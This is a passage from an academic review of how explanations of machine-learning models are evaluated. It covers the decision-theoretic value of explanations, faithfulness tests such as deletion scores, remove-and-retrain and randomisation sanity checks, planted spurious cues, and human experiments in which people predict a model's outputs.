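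*Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026) shows how useful such facts can be in a navigation experiment, although it did not concern explanations of a model. People had to navigate places they could only partly see, and the researchers ranked explanations by how much they should help someone plan a route. Having an explanation shortened people's paths, and higher-ranked explanations shortened them further.

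Facts about the model itself can also be new to the user. They may matter little to an officer who knows all the repayment rates, but they matter a great deal to an auditor or anyone trying to predict what the model will do next.

Predicting a model's output is a special case of the same theory. The unknown state is the output, the action is a guess at it, and a correct guess scores 1 while a wrong one scores 0. The average score is then accuracy, and the behavioural value of an explanation is the simulation gain.

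Of the two banks from earlier, the strict one refuses anyone with a low income or a late payment, and the lenient one refuses only people with both. Suppose you know these rules and see one of the banks refuse an applicant with both problems. You think it is equally likely to be either bank, and you have to predict its decision on someone with a low income and no late payments. Both banks would have refused the first applicant, so your best score without an explanation is 0.50.

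A counterfactual explanation would show which bank refused the applicant. The bank is the lenient one if fixing one problem would have been enough, and the strict one if the applicant had to fix both. You can then predict correctly every time, so the counterfactual is worth 0.50 even to an ideal reasoner. Feature attribution is worth nothing here because each problem scores 0.5 at both banks. The redundancy proof does not apply to the counterfactual because it also depends on which bank's rule produced the refusal, so nobody could compute it from the applicant's record and the refusal alone.

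A high value for predicting the model doesn't guarantee any value for lending, where the officer already sees each recommendation.

### Estimating the best attainable score

The loan example gives the repayment rates, but with real data the evaluator has to estimate them, which is difficult when every input is unique. Suppose a bank has complete records for 1,000 past applicants and no two records are the same. Someone who looked up each record could "predict" all 1,000 outcomes and score 1.00, even if the best possible score on new applicants were 0.80. Such a lookup table overfits, meaning that it matches the past cases but doesn't help predict new ones.

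Hullman and colleagues therefore group similar inputs and treat each group as one signal. They split the data in two, use the first half to estimate how common each state is within each group, and check the resulting decisions on the second half. They try many numbers of groups and keep the one with the best overall score, as long as performance on the two halves differs by no more than a small tolerance, usually 0.01. They group inputs together only if the inputs have the same prediction and similar explanations. Otherwise, an explanation could distinguish inputs within the same group and would seem to add information.

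Grouping can discard useful information. Two X-rays in the same group may differ in a detail that reveals a disease, and a doctor who looks at the originals could use that detail to beat the supposed upper limit. Hullman and colleagues recognise this and recommend that experiments show people the grouped signals too, but it is hard to see how a doctor would work with a composite of several patients' X-rays. In practice, it is better to treat the estimated benchmark as the best performance possible with one particular grouping than as a true limit on people's performance.

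### Demonstrations on X-rays, text and a model's internals

The medical demonstration uses chest X-rays from a public hospital dataset. The state is whether the patient has cardiac dysfunction, which the researchers inferred from two blood tests. The invented decision is whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent, while doing nothing scores a small fixed amount either way. The best policy is to perform the biopsy when the probability of disease exceeds that fixed amount.

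Hullman and colleagues trained a model to predict the disease from X-rays and compared several kinds of explanation. Two were feature attributions: SHAP, and LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction. The others showed the most similar X-ray with the same predicted diagnosis and the most similar one with the opposite prediction. The theoretic value was about 0.12, or roughly 25% of the baseline, which implies that the best score rises from about 0.48 to about 0.60. That is enough to make an experiment worthwhile. But the figure doesn't show which kind of explanation is better, because an ideal reasoner with the X-ray needs none of them. Formats can still differ in how much they convey on their own and in how easily a doctor can use them.

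In this demonstration, the researchers simulated human decisions with a rule-based program that used labels extracted from radiology reports. The human-complementary value therefore depends on how well the program represents a doctor's decisions. No doctor made any decisions, so the researchers could not measure behavioural value.

Two demonstrations on text tasks reuse people's decisions from earlier experiments. In the first, people judged whether reviews were genuine or deceptive. Explanations included similar reviews and heatmaps that highlighted the ten words with the most weight in the model. A control version highlighted ten words at random, and these heatmaps also helped. Random highlights carry no information about the model, so an explanation can have a positive behavioural value without being faithful to the model or even connected to it. In the second, people judged whether a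 text was positive or negative, with highlights from human experts or from the model.

In the last demonstration, an auditor had to decide whether a language model had been trained on toxic or non-toxic comments. The researchers trained one model on each kind and chose one of them at random for each test. The auditor saw a prompt and the model's continuation. The explanation listed up to five features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into many separate patterns, called features. Qwen3-14B, another language model, described each feature and also played the auditor. The result is therefore a change in one program's decisions, and people might find the same descriptions more or less helpful.

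This audit also shows a limit of the redundancy result. In a post that uses a similar audit as its running example, Hullman claims that typical explanations can only help someone extract what is already implicit in the model's inputs and outputs. But here the unknown state is a fact about the model itself, and patterns read from inside the model could reveal something about its training that one prompt and one harmless continuation do not. The explanation would then help even an ideal auditor, and a benchmark based only on the prompt and continuation would be too low.

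### Unknown utilities and other aims

The loan example treats a default and a refused good customer as equally bad, but few banks would. If a repaid loan earned the bank 3 and a default lost it 1, lending to an applicant with x = 0 would earn 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2 on average. The bank should then lend to everyone, so the value of x falls from 0.20 to zero. The evaluation depends on these payoffs, which evaluators often don't know.

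Hullman and colleagues respond by testing many utilities at once. In a choice between lending and refusing, the utility determines a threshold, the probability of repayment above which lending is better. If one signal is at least as valuable as another at every threshold, it is at least as valuable under any utility. This is a good way to compare signals, but they also propose calculating the lowest theoretic value over all thresholds from 0 to 1. That number is zero for every task, because at a threshold of 0 lending is always a best choice and no information can improve it. Evaluators need a narrower range. In the example, x has some value at every threshold between 0.3 and 0.9, so a bank that knows its threshold lies between 0.4 and 0.7 can be sure that x is useful without agreeing on exact costs.

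The value of an explanation also depends on whose utility the evaluator uses, since an explanation that is good for the bank may be bad for Dana. In another blog post, Hullman describes a talk in which the computer scientist Ulrike Luxburg pointed out that a lender has little motive to give its actual reasons for a refusal, because applicants could use them to make minimal changes and get approved.

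Even a utility meant for the applicant can be badly chosen. The paper's example for someone seeking a better decision penalises the squared gap between the desired and the predicted outcome. This works if the only outcomes are approval and refusal. But if the outcome is Dana's score and the target is 20, a plan that takes her to 19 would have a higher utility than one that takes her to 25, although only the second gets her the loan. The utility also leaves out how hard each change would be for her. Both faults lie in this particular utility, and the theory allows a better one.

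Some aims are harder to express as a score. A reader of Hullman's *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* imagined an AI adviser that correctly predicts that a student would regret studying physics because the department mistreats women. If she heard the reason, she might enrol out of indignation. The explanation would then make her decision worse by the adviser's measure, but withholding it would be disrespectful. Hullman replied that a full account of explanations should cover cases where the decision problem may be wrongly specified, and the paper accepts that some decisions do not suit its approach.

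A broader utility would account for part of this example, since the student evidently cares about more than avoiding regret, but it would not account for what the adviser owes her. People can be entitled to reasons whether or not those reasons improve their next decision. If Dana has already found a loan elsewhere, an explanation from the first bank may have no behavioural value for her, but she still has a right to it under the GDPR.

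## Tests against the model itself and against planted flaws

The reasons the bank owes Dana should at least be true of its model, whether or not they improve anyone's next decision. Just over half of recent papers on explainability claim to test this property, called faithfulness. Researchers usually have no right answer to compare an explanation with, so they test it indirectly. They change the input or the model and check whether the explanation fits what happens, or they build a model with a known fault.

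### Deleting what the explanation ranks highest

If a model relied on certain words in a text, its output should change when someone deletes them. A deletion test runs the model on the full input, removes the features that the explanation ranks highest, runs the model again and measures the change in output. In images, the tester usually replaces the pixels with a neutral colour or blurs them.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven text datasets for comparing explanation methods, defined two scores of this kind. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class when it reads the full text x. Let r be the words that the explanation highlights, and measure the probability of the same class each time:

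comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because the model loses confidence without the highlighted words, and low sufficiency, because those words alone are nearly enough for the original prediction. Suppose a model gives "a slow, dull film" a 0.95 probability of being a negative review. The table uses invented probabilities to score three possible explanations of that prediction.

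| Highlighted words | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability from them alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| slow, dull | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| film | 0.97 | −0.02 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

"Film" is a bad explanation by both scores, and the negative value means the model became more confident without it. "Dull" is almost sufficient but has low comprehensiveness, because "slow" still supports the prediction when "dull" is removed. A word the model used can therefore have low comprehensiveness if the input contains a substitute for it.

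Longer explanations also have an unfair advantage. Highlighting all four words would give a sufficiency of zero but explain nothing. DeYoung and colleagues therefore compare methods at equal lengths. They highlight as many words as human annotators marked on average, or highlight the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the text and average the scores. They also score a random ordering of the words, which any useful method should beat.

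These are their results for one model on film reviews:

| Method | Agreement with human highlights | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random order | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention scores are weights the model gives to words as it processes them, and a gradient measures how much the output would change if a word's numerical form changed slightly. Attention agreed best with the human highlights but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods. The contrast was greater on a dataset of medical trial reports. Attention scored 0.506 for agreement with human highlights, against 0.014 for a random order, but its comprehensiveness was no better than random (−0.002 against −0.001). The model was poor at that task, so there may have been little for any explanation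 to identify. Still, these results support evaluating plausibility and faithfulness separately.

LIME did well on faithfulness on most of the datasets. This may be partly because the test resembles LIME, which also alters the input repeatedly and watches the output. DeYoung and colleagues themselves call the best way to measure faithfulness an "open question".

### Removing features and retraining

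Deleting "film" from "a slow, dull film" leaves "a slow, dull", which no reviewer would write. A photograph with thousands of grey pixels is even less natural. The model never saw such inputs in training, so its output may change because they are unnatural rather than because they have lost important information.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their image classifier was right on 76.68% of ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million pictures. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New models trained from scratch on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed was therefore still in the pictures, and most of the first drop in accuracy occurred because the original model hadn't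 been trained on damaged pictures.

Remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, tests an explanation method by retraining the model without the pixels the method ranks highest. The tester ranks the pixels of every training and test image with the method, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, trains five new models on the damaged images, and measures their accuracy on damaged test images. A greater fall in accuracy means a better ranking. The experiment needed 540 modified datasets, so ROAR takes a lot of computation.

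Three common methods did no better than choosing pixels at random: plain gradients, integrated gradients (which add up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one) and guided backpropagation (a gradient calculation that discards negative values at certain steps). Two other methods did far better than random. Both compute scores for 15 noisy copies of the image. One averages the squares of those scores, and the other takes their variance.

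Hooker and colleagues admit that the retrained model is not the model that produced the explanation, but they understate the problem. If a bank's model relies on income alone, a model retrained without income could use employment history instead, which is often correlated with income, and predict almost as well. ROAR would then rate income as unimportant. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on a different attribution method, therefore treats ROAR as evidence about the key features of the dataset more than about a particular model.

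Hooker and colleagues' demonstration has the same problem. They made artificial data with 16 features, four of which carried the signal, and scored the worst possible ranking, which puts the other twelve first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the twelve. With retraining, it fell only once they began removing the four. They conclude that retraining gives the right answer. But all 16 features share a common source of noise, and a model fitted to them can use the twelve to estimate that noise and subtract it. The original model therefore depends on the twelve, and the test without retraining was right about that model. The test with retraining correctly showed which features carry information about the label, which is a different question.

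Retraining also introduces new cues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained model can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If an explanation marks a bird exactly, removing the marked pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole. The retrained model's accuracy could then stay high, which would count against the explanation even though it was correct.

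The most recent and most damaging evidence comes from Song, Cha and Seo's *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised for a workshop in 2026). They blurred the heat maps that explanation methods produce and ran ROAR again. Blurring uses only the heat map, so it can't add information about the model. Yet one kind of blur improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another in 74. Results were similar for ROAD, a variant designed to correct some of ROAR's faults.

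They trace the effect to the shape of the deleted area. On a set of bird photographs, retrained models still reached 71% accuracy after losing a random half of the pixels, but only 28% when the missing half was a solid rectangle. Neither deletion was based on anything about the model, so an explanation method can score better just by producing compact blobs. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that the two methods that did best in their test seemed to remove whole objects, so part of that success may come from the shape of the maps.

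A small example proves that the problem can arise in principle. An image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and its label is the colour of the first. An explanation method ranks the first pixel highest for one model and the second pixel highest for another, so the ranking identifies the model. Someone then replaces every ranking with "first pixel highest". The new rankings contain no information about the model, but ROAR scores them higher because it now always deletes the pixel that determines the label.

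The 81 comparisons overlap because they reuse three datasets and nine kinds of map, and some of the differences are small. Song and colleagues also found no clear effect for the popular method Grad-CAM. But the direction of the differences is consistent enough that a better ROAR score alone should not convince anyone that a method is more faithful.

### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) changed the model instead of the input. A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, drawn as a heat map. If the map explains what a model has learned, destroying that learning should change the map.

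If someone replaced the weights in the bank's formula with random numbers, Dana's feature scores would change. But a program that looked only at her record would still write "your income is modest and your employment history is short," so that sentence can't be an account of the formula.

Adebayo and colleagues ran two checks:

- In the parameter check, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, starting at the output and working down layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after.
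- In the label check, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network could only guess on new images. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

Plain gradients passed, and so did Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heat map from one of the network's last layers. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, because their maps hardly changed however much of the network was random. The maps looked like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using any model. People found them convincing because the outlines matched the object in the picture.

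In maps made with integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several parts of the network had been randomized, but the signs of the scores, which distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it, were scrambled almost immediately. The method multiplies its scores by the pixel values, so the picture stays visible in the map. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that this multiplication makes maps look alike whatever the model's parameters. They add that conclusions from images do not transfer directly to text.

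Later researchers have mostly accepted the principle but disputed what a failure shows. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute failures to the choice of images. In a picture of a single handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so the maps for a trained and a random network may both highlight it. They therefore built pictures for which the two maps should differ, each containing one object from a group that determined the label and one from a group that did not, such as an espresso beside a baboon. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for a random one, so it passed the test, as plain gradients did.

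Yona and Greenfeld rely on example maps, although Adebayo and colleagues had warned against judging maps by eye. Visual judgment is more reliable here because Yona and Greenfeld know which object decides the label. But if both methods pass, the check gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the check as a score. Testers often compare two maps with a standard measure of image similarity, and lower similarity counts as better. One factor in that measure is

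(2 × covariance of the maps + c) / (variance of map A + variance of map B + c)

where c is a small constant. If both maps are random noise, their covariance is about zero and so is the similarity. Pure noise therefore gets an almost perfect score while explaining nothing. Plain gradients are naturally noisy, which may help to explain why they do so well.

A faithful map should also keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot either, so the lake should score near zero before and after randomisation. In some networks, connections that skip layers carry much of the signal past the randomised part, so the output changes little and a faithful explanation should change little too.

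It can be easy to make a method pass the sanity checks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) does this for existing methods by computing scores for every possible label and letting the labels compete for each pixel. This change may improve the explanations, as the paper suggests, but passing the checks cannot establish that it does.

Randomisation remains a standard test. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation measures, lists it among the measures of fidelity and pairs it with the reverse test, in which the tester changes the model without changing its behaviour, so any change in the explanation is a fault. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient. Experiments by Yona and Greenfeld and by Binder and colleagues give reason to be careful even about calling them necessary. A map that stays the same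 for every model on every task isn't explaining any of them, but a map that changes only slightly on one task is weak evidence against a method, and the size of the change is a poor way to rank methods.

### When methods and tests disagree

Different methods can give different explanations of the same prediction, which researchers call the disagreement problem. One cause is that methods can compare the same applicant with different baselines. Dana's feature scores, measured from the bank's average applicant, were −8 for income, −5 for late payments, −5 for postcode and −1 for debt. Another program might measure from a typical successful applicant, who earns 42,000, owes 2,000, has no late payments and lives outside the listed postcodes. That applicant scores 40, and the 25-point difference from Dana divides into −10 for late payments, −7 for debt, −6 for postcode and −2 for income. Income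 is now the least important feature, although it was the most important when measured from the average applicant.

Both sets of scores are exactly right, and a deletion test can't show which is better, because the tester must replace a deleted value with something. If the tester replaces Dana's values one at a time with the average applicant's, her score rises most when her income is replaced, but with the successful applicant's values, it rises most when her late payments are replaced. Each set of scores does better on the test when the tester uses the same point of comparison as that set. Dana would do better to ask which comparison the bank made than which program was right.

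The tests disagree with each other as well. Guided backpropagation has had four different results:

| Test | Guided backpropagation | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, ordinary images (Adebayo and colleagues) | Fails | Pass |
| Random weights, pictures with a known answer (Yona and Greenfeld) | Passes | Pass |
| Covering parts of the image, no retraining (Binder and colleagues) | Much better than gradients | Much worse |
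| Remove and retrain (Hooker and colleagues) | No better than random | No better than random |

The experiments used different networks and images, which may explain some of the differences in their results. But Binder and colleagues ran both a randomisation check and a covering test and still got opposite rankings.

Even the two ERASER scores can favour different kinds of explanation. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared scores for single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases. They tested two fairly small language models on two tasks, including deciding whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, and kept the number of deleted words equal. Single words did best on comprehensiveness, and pairs of phrases did best on sufficiency. The choice of score therefore partly determines which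 kind of explanation looks best, so calling an explanation "more faithful" means little without naming the test.

### Planting a fault and looking for it

Planting a flaw in a model gives the tester a known answer to check explanations against. To test explanations of a lending model, a researcher could add a meaningless code to the records of most past defaulters, train a model on them, and confirm that its predictions change when the code changes. An explanation of that model's refusals should then point to the code. The code is a spurious cue, a feature that is correlated with the label in the training data but has no real connection to it.

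*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo and others, 2020) extended this idea to four kinds of fault: a spurious cue, wrong labels in the training data, weights reset to random values, and inputs unlike the training data. It makes sense to test for each separately, because an attribution that exposes a spurious cue may not help find wrong labels. The earlier randomisation checks fit this scheme as tests for faulty data and faulty weights.

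Planted faults can also show whether a faithfulness score is useful to a developer. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) built a model with a known spurious cue and ran its own faithfulness tests on it. Integrated gradients did worse than a version that averages squared scores over noisy copies of the image, and the paper judged that version the most promising for exposing the cue. This order of work is sensible because it treats a high score on an automatic test as a prediction about which method will find the fault, which developers can then check against the known fault.

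The weakness of most such tests is that the tester knows which flaw to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), also by Adebayo and colleagues, studies users who don't. According to the paper, explanations have often exposed cues that people already knew about or suspected. When the user did not know the cue in advance, the methods it tested were ineffective, especially when the cue was a blurred background. A heat map can show which part of an image the model relies on, but not that the blur there is what matters. If the map highlights the background, a user who already suspects blur can interpret it, but other users may just think the map is poor.

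The methods also raised false alarms, seeming to show that models relied on a cue when they did not. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden fault, and that explanations look suspicious for 60% of faulty models and 30% of sound ones. Of 1,000 models, 60 faulty ones and 270 sound ones would look suspicious, so fewer than one in five of the suspicious-looking models would be faulty. An experiment that uses only faulty models would not reveal this problem.

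*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more positive view. It proposes a measure for comparing explanation methods of every type when nobody knows the cue in advance, and its title claims that some of them "may be effective". The two results are compatible if "effective" here means that an explanation contains enough information to separate a faulty model from a sound one, since a person looking at that explanation can still miss the fault.

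An explanation can also pass all these tests without being useful. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Yang, Du and Hu, 2019) treats faithfulness to the system and usefulness to people as separate properties, and measuring usefulness typically requires people. For example, a complete list of the weights in a 500-feature credit formula would change whenever the formula changed, and it would include any planted code. The list could pass every reasonable test of its connection to the model, but Dana would still not know whether paying off her debt would get her the loan.

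## Experiments in which people predict the model

To find out what an explanation teaches people about how a model decides, researchers ask them to predict the model's outputs and compare those who have seen explanations with those who haven't. These experiments are useful because even a complete explanation, such as a list of all 500 of a model's weights, may teach people nothing. The best-known ones date from 2018 to 2022 and mostly found that explanations improved people's predictions little or not at all, and experiments from 2026 help explain why.

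### The standard design and its safeguards

Suppose the bank wants to know whether feature scores help people learn how its loan model decides. In a learning phase, volunteers study 16 past applicants and the model's decision on each. Half the volunteers also see the feature scores. In the test phase, everyone predicts the model's decisions on 16 new applicants without seeing any feature scores.

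People can learn a good deal from examples alone, so the simulation gain is measured against a group that sees no explanations. Hase and Bansal reported in 2020 that no earlier study had compared explained examples with the same examples unexplained. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, added a third group, which sees heat maps that mark whatever stands out in a picture, regardless of the model. If this group also improved, the likely cause would be that people look more closely at pictures with something drawn on them.

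A volunteer may also do well by judging who will repay a loan instead of predicting what the bank's model will say. If the model is right about 80% of applicants, a loan officer who could always tell who would repay would match it 80% of the time while knowing nothing about it. Researchers prevent this by choosing equal numbers of cases that the model gets right and wrong. The officer would then match the model half the time, no better than guessing.

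The test phase has no explanations because they can give away the output, a problem called label leakage. For example, anyone who knows the average applicant's score and the pass mark can predict Dana's refusal by adding her feature scores to that average. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud as they predicted the outputs of models with five input features. Everyone who saw scores for or against a label ended up adding the bars on each side and choosing the side with the larger total. That strategy works whatever the model has learned, so success with it is weak evidence that a student understands the model. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies in which people had predicted the same cases that the explanations covered.

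Removing the explanations during the test makes it depend on memory, and some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. Later experiments relied less on memory. Colin and colleagues let people look back at the training examples during the test, and Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, put one test case after every two training cases.

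In a counterfactual test, people can keep looking at the explanation because it is about the original input, not the altered copy. Half of the alterations change the output, so someone who always answers "no change" scores 50%. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), users make the alteration themselves, as Doshi-Velez and Kim originally proposed.

People must also answer every question. Otherwise an explanation that covers only a few cases would look good, because people would answer those and skip the rest.

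### Small gains on text and tables

Hase and Bansal tested 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, which gave 39 tests and 2,166 predictions. One model classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Besides LIME, the explanations were:

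- Anchor, which finds a rule such as "if these words are present, the model almost always gives this output";
- prototypes, which show the most similar stored example and the features that make it similar;
- decision boundary, which changes the input step by step until the output flips;
- a combination of all four.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The first two columns of results pool both kinds of test, and the last two pool both kinds of data. Average accuracy before people saw explanations was between 63% and 71%.

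| Explanation | Text | Tables | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | **11.3 ± 8.8** | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototypes | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **9.5 ± 8.6** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Combination | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

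Only LIME on tabular data and the prototype method in the counterfactual test produced gains clearly above zero. But with 20 comparisons, about one would pass the usual significance threshold by chance, and neither p-value (0.014 and 0.032) would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The prototype method is also a classifier, so its gain may be partly due to that classifier being easier to predict.

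This experiment also had no separate control group. The same people predicted the same cases before and after they saw explanations. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but Colin and colleagues object that people may improve because they are doing the task for the second time. If so, the explanations helped even less than the measured gains suggest. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same before-and-after design to test language models' explanations of their own answers.

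Two examples from the counterfactual test show that people needed to know what the output depended on. The model classed "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. LIME gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights and "sucks" only a small negative one. The altered copy replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny" and "moment", so people could work out that the output would stay the same. They got five of six answers right with LIME or prototypes, up from three of six. In another review, Anchor's rule was that the word "bittersweet" made the output positive. The altered copy replaced that word with "teary". The rule gave a sufficient condition for a positive output, but it didn't help people predict the output for a text without "bittersweet". No method improved on the first round for this review.

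Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". The combination got some of the highest ratings, including 5.1 on tables, where it made participants' predictions only 0.3 points more accurate. On text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Ratings may still be modestly linked to accuracy, but they can't replace testing how well people predict the system.

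Arora and colleagues tried to give explanations a better chance to help. Their 173 online participants worked with models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are right about 60% of the time on this task and the models nearly 90%, so participants were unlikely to predict the models well just by judging the reviews themselves. In each round, they guessed the model's output and then edited the review to lower the model's confidence. During training, the prediction and the highlighted words updated as they typed. The session lasted 90 minutes, and the average participant saw the model's response to about 225 different texts.

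Explanations didn't help people predict the models' outputs. For a linear model, which gives each word a fixed weight and adds the weights up, people's accuracy was 53.1% without explanations and 54.5% with them. The highlights showed this model's own weights, so unfaithful explanations can't be the reason they didn't help. For BERT, an older Google language model that is much more complex than the linear one, the estimated effect of LIME explanations was zero, with an interval from −5.5 to 5.4 points.

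These figures probably understate what people had learned by the end, because Arora and colleagues averaged all 30 guesses, including early ones made when participants had seen few or no explanations. But the average of 54.5% is so close to chance that participants cannot have improved dramatically in later guesses.

The editing task did separate the methods. For BERT, the most successful explanations came from a linear model that Arora and colleagues had trained to imitate it. Participants saw highlights in the text and the 20 words that this imitation linked most strongly to each class. Once these aids were removed, they flipped BERT's output in 31.6% of test reviews, compared with 12.4% for the control group. The result for the linear model's own weights is less certain. The paper describes a three-point advantage in lowering confidence as significant, but the interval in its table runs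 from −0.2 to 6.0.

Editing an input to change the model's confidence is an easier test of what people know about the model than predicting its output. A person who has learned that "my family" makes the model more likely to classify a review as fake can delete the phrase to lower the model's confidence in that label. To predict the output, they would have to weigh the phrase against every other word in the review.

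### Images, and whether faithfulness matters

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online for three image tasks and analysed data from about 240 participants per task, with about 30 in each group. Participants studied five images with the model's outputs, predicted the outputs for seven new images, and repeated this twice with fresh images. In the wolf-and-husky task, the model relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. The leaf task used two plant families that people couldn't tell apart by shape. The fox task used kit foxes and red foxes, which the model often confused. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions without explanations and with one of the more successful explanation methods for that task.

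| Task | Explanation | After 5 examples | After 10 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf or husky | None | 55.7 | 66.2 | 62.9 |
| Wolf or husky | Grad-CAM | 77.6 | 85.7 | 84.1 |
| Leaves | None | 70.1 | 76.8 | 78.6 |
| Leaves | Plain gradients | 83.2 | 88.7 | 82.4 |
| Foxes | None | 58.8 | 62.2 | 58.8 |
| Foxes | Plain gradients | 61.7 | 60.2 | 58.2 |

Grad-CAM's gain of about 21 points on wolves and huskies is large. Three of the six methods helped on that task and three on the leaves, but only one, an average of gradients over noisy copies of the image, helped on both. No method helped with the foxes. The explanation a person saw accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores on wolves and huskies and 4% on leaves, so differences between people mattered far more. People who saw the meaningless heat maps did slightly worse than the control group on two tasks and slightly better on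 the leaves, so extra attention doesn't explain the gains.

Colin and colleagues compared each method's benefit with its score on a deletion test to see whether more faithful methods were more useful. They found no positive relationship, and some of the least useful methods had among the best faithfulness scores. This is a strong reason for caution about choosing a method by its deletion score. It is weaker evidence about faithfulness itself, because the study compared only six methods and deletion tests feed the model unnatural images.

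In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by making both the data and the classifier, so they knew exactly what decided each output. Their 200 participants saw line graphs of measurements over time, with a heat map over the stretch that supposedly determined the class. Each group saw heat maps that overlapped the true stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without. The heat maps stayed in view throughout, which is less of a risk here because they show where to look in the graph, not which class the classifier chose.

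People predicted the model less accurately when the heat maps were 70% or 55% faithful than when they were 100% faithful, so faithfulness matters. But accuracy was no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the results were inconclusive on whether it was worse at 85% than at 100%. Raising a method's faithfulness from 85% to 90% may therefore not help its users. With less faithful heat maps, fewer people worked out the rule, rather than everyone scoring slightly lower. An average gain of five points could therefore mean that one person in ten has understood the model and the rest have learned nothing.

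Even with perfectly correct heat maps, only some participants did much better than chance. When Baer and colleagues asked what pattern the classifier had used, some participants who had predicted well named the wrong one, so accurate prediction doesn't prove that a person can state the rule. People's ratings of their own understanding correlated with their accuracy only when the heat maps were fully correct. This makes such ratings hard to rely on, because users of a real model can't know how correct its explanations are. The experiment had no group without heat maps, so it measures the effect of making an explanation worse, not the full simulation gain.

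### Simple models and their mistakes

Using a simple model may matter more than explaining a complex one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018) tested this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some could see the model's weights (for example, $350,000 for each bathroom), while others saw only the inputs and the predicted price. Except for one apartment near the end, everyone saw the same predictions for the same apartments, so any difference between groups came from how the model was presented.

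In the first experiment, with about 250 people per group, those who saw the two-feature model with its weights were best at predicting its prices. By a rough calculation from the published test statistic, their advantage was 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. A second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same result. The weights stayed in view during the test, but the researchers wanted to know whether people could carry out the calculation, so this isn't label leakage in the usual sense. With eight features, the group that saw the weights predicted the model less accurately than the groups that didn't.

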